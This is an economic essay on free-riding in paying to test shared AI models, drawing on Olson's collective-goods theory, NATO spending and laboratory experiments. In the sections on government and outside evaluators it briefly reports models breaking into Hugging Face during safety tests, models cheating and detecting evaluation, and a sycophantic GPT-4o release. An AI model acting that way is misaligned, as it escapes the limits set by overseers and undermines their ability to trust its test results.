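$$v_2>\frac{v_1}{1+\ln(k v_1/c)}.$$

Here c is the $200 cost of an hour and k is 0.002, so the right side is about $853,000.

| Next largest stake | Hours that user would buy alone | Dominant user's loss if it buys nothing | Total hours when the dominant user goes first |
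|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | $4 million | 1,844 |
| $500,000 | 805 | $800,000 | 1,844 |
| $1 million | 1,151 | $400,000 | 1,151 |
| $2 million | 1,498 | $200,000 | 1,498 |
| $3.5 million | 1,778 | $114,000 | 1,778 |

The group suffers most when the other user is just large enough to be worth free-riding on. If the next largest stake is slightly above $853,000, the total drops from 1,844 hours to about 1,072, and the group's expected loss rises from about $271,000 to $1.27 million. In the original example, the next largest stake is $100,000, so the dominant user would gain nothing by going first.

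The cut-off also depends on the curve. In Varian's example, the first mover pays only if the other user values the good less than about 37 per cent as much as the first mover does. That example matches the power curve with e equal to 1, which would put the cut-off at about $1.47 million.

If the user with the smaller stake goes first, it buys nothing and the dominant user buys 1,844 hours, the same as when they choose simultaneously. Choosing in turn can therefore lower the total but never raise it. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) also reports a lower total in one version of the game tested in the laboratory.

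Varian advises letting the user that cares least go first, and an auction would bring that about. The dominant user would pay up to about $355,000 to go first, and the newcomer up to about $368,000. The newcomer would bid more because going first would let it free-ride on a user that will do more checking.

Even with income effects, total checking falls if the richest user goes first in the three-user example with equal interest and skill. That user commits to spending 1/2 instead of 4/3, and the middle user raises its spending from 1/3 to 3/4. The total drops from 5/3 to 5/4, and the middle user now pays three fifths of the cost.

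### Whether a firm can commit to doing little

The dominant user saves $355,000 only if the newcomer believes that the dominant user will not check later. Olson's dominant user could not credibly threaten to withhold its checking, because the small users could not have replaced it. Here someone else could do the checking, but the newcomer still has to be convinced that the dominant user will not.

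The dominant user can't convince others that it will never buy testing just by having bought none so far. Romano and Yildirim study games in which each side sees what the other has contributed and can then add to its own contribution but never reduce it. Checking a model fits this description, since users can always buy more hours of testing but can't return those they have used. They find that the first mover's advantage disappears in the standard model of giving to a collective good, because the others know that a leader who contributes little will want to add more after they have chosen. Their proof assumes that both sides contribute something, which is not true of the two large users here, but the reasoning carries over. If the dominant user holds back but can still buy hours later, the newcomer can wait for it to do so.

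A user can commit itself to a lot of checking by doing it, but to commit to only a little, it must make itself unable to do more. A fixed budget might do this. If the board sets the testing budget once a year and a version of the model lasts four months, extra money may arrive too late to matter. But if the newcomer did wait, the dominant user's first hour of checking would cost $200 and save it $8,000, and few boards would refuse extra money on those terms.

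Announcing that the firm won't test is weaker still. In *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, Chang (2020) studied non-binding announcements by people who don't know how much the others value the good. For a collective good, these announcements convey no information in equilibrium, probably because every user, whatever its stake, would like the others to think it won't contribute. Chang found that such announcements can work well when a club can exclude non-contributors from the good.

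Unlike an announcement, a start-up cost can keep the dominant user from buying hours. Suppose the newcomer has already bought its 1,778 hours. The dominant user would gain only about $930 by raising the total to 1,844. If getting access and building tests would cost more than that, the dominant user stays out and the newcomer goes on paying.

The reverse can also last. If the newcomer expects the dominant user to pay, it buys nothing, and the dominant user pays any start-up cost up to about $3.5 million. Either user may end up paying, depending on what each expects of the other, and those expectations may rest only on who paid last time. We therefore can't tell who has the most at stake in a real model from who pays to check it.

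### Not knowing the other user's stake

The calculation assumed that the dominant user knew exactly how much the newcomer had at stake. Suppose instead that the dominant user must choose its hours first, cannot add more later, and thinks the newcomer is equally likely to have $3.5 million or $100,000 at stake.

An hour the dominant user buys is now useful only if the other user turns out to be small, because a large one would have bought that hour itself. The dominant user therefore counts each hour at half its value and buys 1,498 hours. Its expected total cost is about $457,000, slightly less than the $469,000 if it bought all 1,844 hours. Buying nothing would cost it about $2.06 million on average, since half the time nobody would check.

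The dominant user would buy some hours unless it were more than 97.5 per cent sure that the other user had $3.5 million at stake. If it were 95 per cent sure, it would buy 347 hours.

Uncertainty therefore protects the other large user from having to pay for everything, but in this example it doesn't keep the total from falling. If the other user has $3.5 million at stake, it adds 280 hours and brings the total to 1,778, but if it is small, the total stays at 1,498. Had both chosen at the same time, the total would have been 1,844 hours in either case.

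When every user's valuation is private, people who contribute in turn, each seeing the earlier contributions, can instead give more on average than people who all contribute at once. Bag and Roy's *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information* (2008) gives conditions under which this happens. The 2011 journal version explains that early contributors who don't know how much later ones value the good are likely to be cautious about free-riding on them.

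Most companies that build on a shared model are closer to this position, since they can only guess at the other customers' stakes. Varian's result is more worrying where a few large customers know each other well, as the biggest banks in one country might.

The developer can influence which case applies, because it can publish a list of the checks its customers have finished or keep the list private. *Voluntary contributions to a public good* (Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert, 2025) models two contributors and finds that contributing in turn best deters people with high valuations from free-riding, while contributing at the same time best deters people with low ones. A fundraiser therefore raises the most by having people contribute in turn if high valuations are common or far above the low ones, and by having them contribute at the same time otherwise. Customers' stakes in a shared AI model probably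 differ enough to favour publishing the list, but only while customers are unsure of one another's stakes.

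## Evidence from military alliances and laboratory experiments

Testing Olson's argument requires knowing what each member of a group gains from a collective good and what each contributes to it. Companies that share an AI model rarely publish either figure. Governments publish their defence budgets, and experimenters decide what each player gains. Much of the evidence therefore comes from military alliances and from laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums of money.

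### What NATO's members paid in 1964

A nuclear force that deters an attack on one NATO member also deters attacks on the others. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated this deterrence as a collective good and asked which allies would pay for it. They imagined two countries whose people have the same incomes and tastes, but Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis. If both spent the same share of their income on defence, Big Atlantis would spend twice as much. One more unit of defence would then cost either country the same but be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. Either Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less, so Big Atlantis would end up spending the larger share of its income.

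They therefore predicted that larger allies would, on average, spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence. Their data covered fourteen members in 1964, excluding Iceland. The United States, with a gross national product (GNP) of $569 billion, spent 9.0 per cent of it on defence, while Luxembourg, with a GNP of about $0.5 billion, spent 1.7 per cent.

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the countries by GNP and by the percentage of GNP they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If size and spending were unrelated, a positive correlation at least that strong would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Different data for 1960 gave 0.635. The larger allies were often richer per person, but allowing for that did not weaken the relation.

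The result is weaker than it seems. It is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which checks for a positive relation but not a negative one. With so few countries, one or two can also change the correlation a great deal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent of its GNP on defence, more than any ally except the United States, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Without the United States, it falls to 0.36, which is not significant. Without both countries, it is 0.65, so the pattern doesn't depend on the United States alone. But excluding Portugal after seeing the data can make the theory look better supported than it is.

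Olson's simplest version, in which the largest member pays for everything, clearly fails. In 1960, the United States did about 74 per cent of the fourteen allies' military spending, which was far from all of it but more than its roughly 63 per cent share of their combined national income.

For shared depots and pipelines, the NATO allies negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, so a country that wanted another depot paid only part of its price. The United States paid 37 per cent of these costs. Across the fourteen countries, the larger ones spent a smaller share of their income on this infrastructure, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Olson and Zeckhauser had predicted that sharing the cost of each further unit (marginal cost sharing) would remove the tendency for large members to pay a disproportionate share. Here the tendency reversed, probably because the smaller allies had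 other reasons to pay. The facilities were all in continental Europe, brought foreign currency to their host countries, and eventually became those countries' property.

Olson and Zeckhauser also looked beyond NATO. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies came closer to paying their full assessments, or exceeded them by more, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation between a donor's size and the share of its income it gave was 0.77 in 1960 data. In a different set for 1962 it was 0.44, which was not statistically significant with only twelve donors. They thought countries' special interest in their present and former colonies might explain the weaker pattern.

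### Why the pattern weakened

*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) reports that researchers noticed after the mid-1960s that the pattern no longer held. The usual explanation is that defence spending buys several things, only some of which benefit the other allies. For example, British troops in Northern Ireland mainly served Britain, and Greek and Turkish forces in Cyprus served Greece and Turkey.

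NATO also changed its strategy. Until 1966 it relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which could protect another ally at almost no extra cost. In 1967 it adopted a doctrine of flexible response, which required allies to answer an attack in proportion, so they needed conventional troops. Troops stationed on one border cannot defend another at the same time, and an ally that neglected its own forces might become the weak point that invited an attack. Allies therefore had more private reasons to pay for their own forces.

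Sandler and Murdoch tested burden-sharing for each year from 1990 to 1999. They found no significant relation between an ally's national income and the share of it spent on defence, although the correlation was positive and rose gradually towards the end of the decade. They also found that what each ally gained from defence still matched significantly with what it paid. A broader measure that included other spending on security gave the same results.

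This supports the private-benefits explanation but does not prove it. In a group as small as NATO, a moderate relation can easily fail to reach significance. The large allies also cut their defence budgets by more than the small ones after the Cold War, which alone would weaken any link between size and spending. Sandler and Murdoch expected the large allies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs again, because NATO was growing and taking on tasks that benefit every member, such as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Their data end in 1999, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed the threat to the allies, so they are a poor guide to who pays for NATO now.

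Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, point out that researchers had rarely checked whether size and defence spending also go together in countries without allies. If large countries spend more everywhere, perhaps because they have wider interests, the 1964 figures show little about free-riding. The best reply is NATO's infrastructure, for which each government paid a fixed percentage of every project. The same governments, at about the same time, shared these costs in the opposite pattern, which a general taste for military spending in large countries would not explain.

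### How students share the cost of a collective good

In a laboratory, researchers set each player's gains and so don't have to guess them. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, recruited 126 students at the University of Wisconsin. In each of fourteen rounds, a computer paired each student with a stranger, and each could buy up to twenty units of a good for ten cents apiece. Every unit raised both players' earnings, but by less than the one before. The gains had no income effects. Alone, one player would have bought nine units and the other eight, while seventeen units in total would have maximized their combined earnings.

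In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, 192 students in Nottingham played fifteen rounds of a similar game, again with changing partners. Each player had seventeen tokens to keep or contribute. In one version, the player who gained more from contributions would have given fifteen tokens as the only contributor, and the other player would have given six. The pair would have done best by contributing about 23 tokens between them.

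Each experiment compared players who chose simultaneously with players who chose in turn. The predictions assume that players care only about their own earnings. In the second column, the contribution of the player who gains more comes first.

| Game | Predicted contributions | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues, simultaneous | 9 and 0 | 9 | 8.55 |
| Andreoni and colleagues, player who gains more goes first | 0 and 8 | 8 | 7.15 |
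| Gächter and colleagues, simultaneous | 15 and 0 | 15 | 14.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues, player who gains less goes first | 15 and 0 | 15 | 13.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues, player who gains more goes first | 0 and 6 | 6 | 10.2 |

Four of the five totals are close to the prediction, and all five are far below the best amount for the pair. The theory is much worse at predicting who pays. When Andreoni and colleagues' players chose simultaneously, the theory predicted that one would buy nine units and the other none, but on average they bought 4.4 and 4.1. In the last five rounds, only 1 per cent of pairs matched the prediction exactly. The two players gained almost the same amount from the good, so splitting the cost evenly was an obvious solution.

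When Gächter and colleagues made the gains more unequal, the contributions also became more unequal. With simultaneous choices, the player who gained more gave an average of 10.5 of its 17 tokens (about 62 per cent), while the other gave 3.8 of 17 (about 22 per cent). The player who gained more received about 60 per cent of the benefit but made about 73 per cent of the contributions. This is exploitation in Olson's sense, but far milder than the theory's prediction that one player would make all the contributions.

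### How players treat someone who gives little

In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, players who went first bought nothing only about a quarter of the time, though the theory predicts they always will. In 31 per cent of those cases, the second player bought nothing either. A selfish second player would have bought eight units, earning 35 cents and leaving the first player with $1.14. Those who refused gave up the 35 cents to deny the first player the $1.14.

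Gächter and colleagues found the same willingness to punish. When the player who gained less went first, the other gave less than would have maximised its own earnings in 49 per cent of games. This happened in only 9 per cent of games when the player who gained more went first, but that player still earned less than when both chose simultaneously. It earned 1,203 points on average, compared with 1,289 under simultaneous choice and the 1,340 it should have earned by giving nothing. Total contributions fell when the player who gained more went first, as Varian predicted, but by less than half the predicted amount.

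Players were much less willing to reward generosity. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, players who went first bought eight or more units 24 times, and the median reply was to buy nothing. Gächter and colleagues found that rewards became rarer with experience while punishment became more common.

This difference matters most when one player gains far more than the other. Gächter and colleagues ran a second version in which, acting alone, the player who gained less would have contributed two tokens and the other fifteen. The theory then predicts that the player who gains more will contribute everything, whoever goes first. When that player went first, they earned 1,164 points on average, very close to the predicted 1,150. For a fairer outcome, they would have had to give less and trust the other player to reward them by contributing, which the students seldom did.

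Players also accept free-riding when sharing the cost would be wasteful. Andreoni and colleagues ran a third game with a best shot good, meaning that only the larger purchase counted. In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of pairs did exactly what the theory predicted, with the first player buying nothing and the second buying eight units. When purchases added up, 17 per cent of pairs matched the theory. Only 11 per cent of players in the third game bought nothing after the first player had bought nothing. The researchers concluded that people judge a selfish choice partly by whether a fair one was available.

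Fundraisers often find that early gifts encourage later ones, which is the opposite of crowding out. Gächter and colleagues review several such cases in an earlier version of their paper. When John List and David Lucking-Reiley increased the money already in hand at the start of a campaign from 10 to 67 per cent of its goal, later contributions rose almost sixfold. Some Dutch churches collected more for outside causes with open baskets than with closed bags. Early gifts may persuade later donors that a cause is worthwhile, or people may simply want to do as others do. But in the laboratory experiments that Gächter and colleagues review, having one player lead raised the total little or not at all. In one experiment, a small improvement disappeared when players had unequal amounts of money and did not know how unequal the amounts were.

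### What happens when incomes are unequal

Greater inequality in players' gains need not change how much they give in total. Gächter and colleagues' second version reduced only one player's gains. Pairs gave 14.3 tokens on average, the same as in the first version with simultaneous choices. The simple theory also predicts no change.

Income inequality can change total contributions to a public good through income effects. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) models two people who share a fixed total income. Shifting income between them doesn't change total contributions while both contribute, but once the poorer person stops giving, further inequality raises the total.

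A laboratory experiment by Itaya and colleagues broadly supported the model's predictions about how much people give, but not about when they give. The model predicts that when two people's incomes are fairly equal, both will want to give first. In the experiment, people with relatively low incomes preferred to give first, but those with relatively high incomes preferred to wait. Itaya and colleagues suggest that the choice may depend on how people feel about the risk of not knowing what the other will do. Because people gave in pairs, the experiment can't show how inequality affects total giving in a large group.

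### What carries over to checking AI models

The closest laboratory match for the example with sixty-one users is Gächter and colleagues' second version, when the player who gained more went first. As Olson predicted, one player paid for nearly everything. The larger gain in that experiment was less than twice the smaller, while the dominant user in the example has forty times as much at stake as each small user. A wider gap probably makes Olson's prediction more likely to hold, because a fair division is harder to see. A dominant user that publishes its checks first should therefore not expect small users to reward it by paying for more.

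Two-player games are a poor guide to how punishment works in larger groups. Suppose again that a second large user has $3.5 million at stake and that the dominant user has committed itself to buying nothing. The second user could retaliate by stopping at 1,500 hours instead of 1,778, which would cost it about $19,000 and the dominant user about $85,000. But the sixty small users, who had done nothing to provoke it, would lose about $127,000 between them. Punishing one small user is harder still, because nobody can withhold a repair from that user alone.

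Weimann and colleagues' experiments with large groups suggest that group size alone does not stop people contributing. Experience may reduce contributions more. Andreoni and colleagues' pairs bought 8.55 units on average when they chose simultaneously, but only 7.16 in the last five rounds. The users of a shared model might also contribute generously when it is new and then lose interest. However, the experimenters kept changing the students' partners so that nobody could build a reputation. Companies that use several versions of the same model could build one if they can see who has paid for checks.

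The students in both experiments also knew exactly what the other player gained, which companies usually don't know about each other. A company that sees another customer contribute nothing can't tell whether that customer is free-riding or has very little at stake, so its managers have less reason to feel cheated. They are also less free to act on the feeling. A student can give up 35 cents out of annoyance, but a manager would have to convince a finance department to accept a $19,000 loss in order to punish another customer.

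NATO is a better model than laboratory experiments for how organisations behave, because its members are governments spending large sums over many years. Its history also shows that free-riding is easy to miss when a member's spending mostly benefits itself. Portugal spent a larger share of its income on defence than Germany did, but much of that money may have done little for the alliance. Similarly, a small company that tests a shared model only on its own documents might spend a large share of its revenue on testing and still contribute almost nothing to other users. To find out whether small users free-ride on a large one, researchers have to separate the tests that help everybody from those that help only the company that paid for them.

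## Who checks shared AI models in 2026 and whether a dominant checker exists

The company that builds a shared AI model also runs most of the tests that the public hears about. Olson's theory would predict that the user with the largest stake in the model does the checking. That user could be a big customer or a government acting for its whole population. The developer fits the theory less well, because it sells the model to everyone else in the group.

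### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, about 353 (68 per cent) were internal, which leaves about 166, or a little over two per system card.

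The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments provides most of the funding. Some concentration would arise by chance with so few evaluators, but in the mapping, funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

These figures count evaluations rather than the hours or money spent on them. A quick run of an old test set and a month of expert red-teaming each count as one, so the developers' share of the work could be well above or below 68 per cent. Developers also write the cards and choose which tests to cite. A card leaves out whatever customers and researchers discover after release, and the mapping could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. The label "internal" is also ambiguous, since a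 developer may run a test that academics wrote. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the distinction between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes unclear.

Outsiders do more of the checking on some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. A summary of the paper by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, adds that outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously. So the 68 per cent describes the tests that developers chose to cite, and the balance looks different for harms they seldom write about.

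### What developers check and publish

A developer has good reasons to check its own models. Customers leave a model that fails them, and the developer can repair a flaw it finds without asking anyone. The repair then reaches every user, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The test results a developer publishes also reach everyone, but they are hard to compare with other developers' results. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single release. A customer choosing between two developers' models would therefore find few scores in common. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks work less as standard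 measurements than as flexible marketing material.

Some episodes are worse than selective reporting. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. The specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking differed substantially from the version it released. Outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, partly because developers prompt their models in non-standard ways.

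Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, however, that developers have used mildly frightening results to their advantage, because a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive. If he is right, the prospect of publicity leads developers to run some checks that customers would never have asked for, but it favours the checks that make headlines. The interviews in the study of social impacts are consistent with this, as developers said they gave disclosure low priority unless it helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

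Most large developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe how they test for serious dangers and how they will respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's framework commits it to outside evaluation only "when available and feasible", and only if the company thinks a release needs deeper testing.

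### How large the largest customers are

Good evidence on how unequal a model's customers are comes from Anthropic, which published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In 2026 the five biggest customers together accounted for about 25 per cent, and none for more than 10 per cent. The largest of the five can't be smaller than their average, so its share was between about 5 and 10 per cent. (ITPro gives the period as January to September, while a Bloomberg report on the filing dates its figures for cloud sales to the first half of the year.)

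A customer's share of revenue is only a rough measure of its share of the stakes. Citing an earlier article, 程 (2026) reports in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that some investors have guessed that the two 12 per cent customers are Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are tools for programmers that also offer rival developers' models. If the guess is correct, these customers' stakes would be smaller than their bills suggest, because much of the loss from a bad answer falls on their own users, and they can steer those users to another model when Anthropic's gets worse.

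Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own platforms, bill the customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). If each platform counted as one customer, the biggest would account for at least 16 per cent of revenue. But a platform does not act on the model's answers, so it mostly risks losing its fee. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to an analysis in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

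Customers also differ in how much they stand to lose for each dollar they spend. The table applies the shortfall formulas with the original $10 million total stake. In the first row, a customer with 10 per cent of the revenue is assumed to lose three times as much per dollar as everyone else. In the last row, a customer with 5 per cent is assumed to lose a third as much.

| Basis for the largest user's share | Stake share | Hours short of the optimum | Remaining loss | Net waste |
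|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue, triple the loss per dollar | 25% | 693 | $400,000 | $161,000 |
| Each of the two biggest customers in 2025 | 12% | 1,060 | $833,000 | $521,000 |
| Upper limit for 2026 | 10% | 1,151 | $1 million | $670,000 |
| Lower limit for 2026 | 5% | 1,498 | $2 million | $1.60 million |
| 5% of revenue, a third of the loss per dollar | 1.7% | 2,030 | $5.8 million | $5.29 million |

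The waste ranges from less than 2 per cent of what the group could gain to more than half of it, so the evidence doesn't support a single figure. The choice of curve adds uncertainty, because these users would buy between 12 and 70 per cent of the best number of hours on the exponential curve, but between 2 and 25 per cent on the power curve with e equal to 1. The prospectus does suggest that the 40 per cent user in the main example is too large, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI's customers may be quite different.

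### Whether large customers check at all

The largest customer is probably big enough to pay for some checking alone. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer that accounted for 5 per cent of that would have spent about $814 million in six months. On the example's curve, a user buys its first hour of checking once its stake passes $100,000. This customer would reach that point if it expected flaws to cost it a dollar for every $8,000 it spent. Anthropic's customers therefore look like a privileged group.

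That calculation assumes that nobody else has checked the model. The developer has already run hundreds or thousands of tests before a customer sees it, so an additional hour of checking by the customer is worth much less. A firm that can change models in a day also has less reason to pay for a thorough search for flaws in one of them. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that the contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

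Customers that do want to check are at a disadvantage. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that firms building on a developer's model need tests in their own setting, but rarely have the developer's data and logs, which such tests require. They also warn against applying a finding from one setting, group of users or model version to another. A large customer's results may therefore be of little use to others even if it publishes them.

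Some customers do check shared models and share what they find. The clearest case is the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis alarm, and another is the programmers who complained about Claude Code. Neither case shows that the customer with the most at stake does the checking. Michigan was one of hundreds of hospitals with the alarm, and its researchers could publish the result, a private benefit that can give a smaller user a reason to check.

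### What governments check

A government's stake covers more than the losses of a model's users, because the model can also harm citizens who never use it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety tests. A customer of OpenAI that counted only its own losses would have paid nothing to prevent that. Judged only by how much it stands to lose, a large country's government is the closest thing to Olson's "great" member.

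*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions, including the European Union, India and Singapore, that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up safety institutes or similar bodies to test AI models. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government tests the most advanced models. South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data.

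Because these arrangements are voluntary, a developer can limit what the government sees. A government that wants 3,000 hours of checking and can pay for them may still get fewer.

Governments are also in the position of the NATO allies. If American tests lead a developer to repair a model, the repair protects people in Lisbon and Nairobi too, so other governments have less reason to pay for tests. This does no harm when a flaw appears everywhere, but it leaves a gap like that of the sixty rural clinics when a flaw appears only in some countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that a small number of high-income countries hold most of the standing capacity for evaluation. It found no body on record with its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years to test AI systems in African settings. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, as far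 as the public record shows, not the computing power. Two African organisations, Sunbird and Lelapa, have produced good evaluations as single projects, but project money runs out and models need testing again after each update.

A government's spending on checks also depends on politics in a way that a bank's does not. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, considers Britain's safety infrastructure politically vulnerable and has paid for polling and communications to defend it.

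### What outside evaluators say about cost and capacity

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names only a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside the British and American government bodies. Their work is often public. For example, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both made in partnership with the developers.

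Evaluators who spoke to Axios in July 2026 complained mainly about time and access. Some said they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they reach the limit before they can run a large test. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that models have also become better at cheating and at noticing when they are being tested. He added that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

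A deadline limits testing as the hospital's fixed budget does, except that money can't extend it. Ten testers with five working days have about 400 hours, less than a quarter of what the dominant user in the main example would buy. If the usage cap also halves what they find in an hour, testing removes only about a third of the expected loss before the model goes on sale. This shortfall comes from the deadline and the cap rather than free-riding, so a donor who doubled the evaluators' budget would change little.

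Other tests lack funding. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws on the market used by hackers and governments, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Three flaws at the higher price would cost $300,000, the same start-up cost that kept the user with a 5 per cent share from checking.

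Outside evaluators get their money from few sources. In 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million for research, field-building and testing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the charities Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the principal supporters, along with a fund that the developers' own association supports. Epoch AI draws on several sources. According to its *Support us* page, it charges industry partners at least as much as a consultant would and puts the profits into its mission, mainly public research. For comparison, Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. That spending and FAR.AI's commitments pay for different things, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its spending goes on checks. But 1 per cent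 of the $9.7 billion would be about three times FAR.AI's 2025 commitments.

Charitable donors don't fit Olson's theory, because they pay for checks on models whose flaws may not harm them. A donor that counted every user's loss as its own would fund checks up to the socially optimal level, but real donors have limited budgets and other causes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the task.

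### Three models of too little evaluation

Several recent economic papers agree that the market provides too little AI evaluation, but they differ on why.

Catalini and colleagues trace the problem to tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys unchecked AI on such a task keeps the gain and spreads the risk across everyone else. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, and propose that governments treat verification infrastructure as a public good and hold firms liable for rare disasters. Their model assumes infinitely many, infinitely small firms, so none can be a dominant contributor. It also combines checks that are worth their cost to the group but not to a single firm with checks that would cost more than they save everyone together. Sharing the cost would not help with the second kind, which the group is right to skip.

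Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the model's true quality plus a bias plus random error, and the error grows as the benchmark's validity falls. Validity falls when models find the questions too easy or have seen them in training. Let B be validity, V(B) its value to society, I the investment in it and C(I) the cost. Investment is at its best for society when

$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I}=C'(I).$$

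A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value and stops when

$$\alpha\,V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I}=C'(I).$$

This is Olson's stopping rule with α in place of F. The model has one producer and no users who could contribute, so the producer is a dominant contributor of a sort, but there are no smaller contributors to free-ride on it. The proof assumes only that α is less than one, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Esposito and Zhang add that good questions get more expensive as AI models improve, because fewer people can write them.

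The simulation by Dave and colleagues includes many unequal consumers, but none of them pays for evaluation. Its four kinds of funder give money to the developers. The main set-up starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more in a preset order, so a refusal to pay can't reduce the amount of checking. Developers who chase scores still invest in the wrong things, because the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, and at times too little to communication and safety. A real dominant checker could cause the same problem by testing for what matters to itself.

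None of the three papers models a group in which one unequal member pays and the others decide whether to join in.

### Whether a seller can be the dominant user

In Olson's theory, group members pay for a good because they use it, whereas a developer pays for checks on something it sells. One could object that the theory does not describe developers, and that competition for customers will make them check enough.

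Esposito and Zhang's α helps to test this. A developer doesn't bear its users' losses directly, but it loses a fraction α of them when customers leave, demand lower prices or sue. It therefore stops checking when α times the group's marginal benefit equals the cost of one more hour. The shortfall formulas then hold with α instead of the largest user's stake share.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough illustration. Kahn gives the cost of serving its customers in the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.28 billion, so a lost dollar of sales costs the company about 85 cents. Suppose customers respond to $100 of expected losses by spending $20 less. Then α is about 0.17, the developer stops checking about 886 hours too soon, and the waste is about $311,000. The $20 is a guess, and the evidence on it is mixed. The contracts make leaving easy, but in a poll of 500 American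 executives by the automation company Zapier, reported by ITPro, 47 per cent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier switched off its service tomorrow. Executives may exaggerate when answering a hypothetical question, but a developer has little reason to check on behalf of customers that can't leave.

If an hour of checking costs everyone the same, the developer does the checking whenever α is larger than the biggest customer's stake share. If that share is 5 to 10 per cent, customers only need to cut their spending by $6 to $12 for each $100 they expect to lose. Developers can also see inside their models and don't have to wait for access, so finding each flaw probably costs them less. Both points are consistent with the 68 per cent in the system cards.

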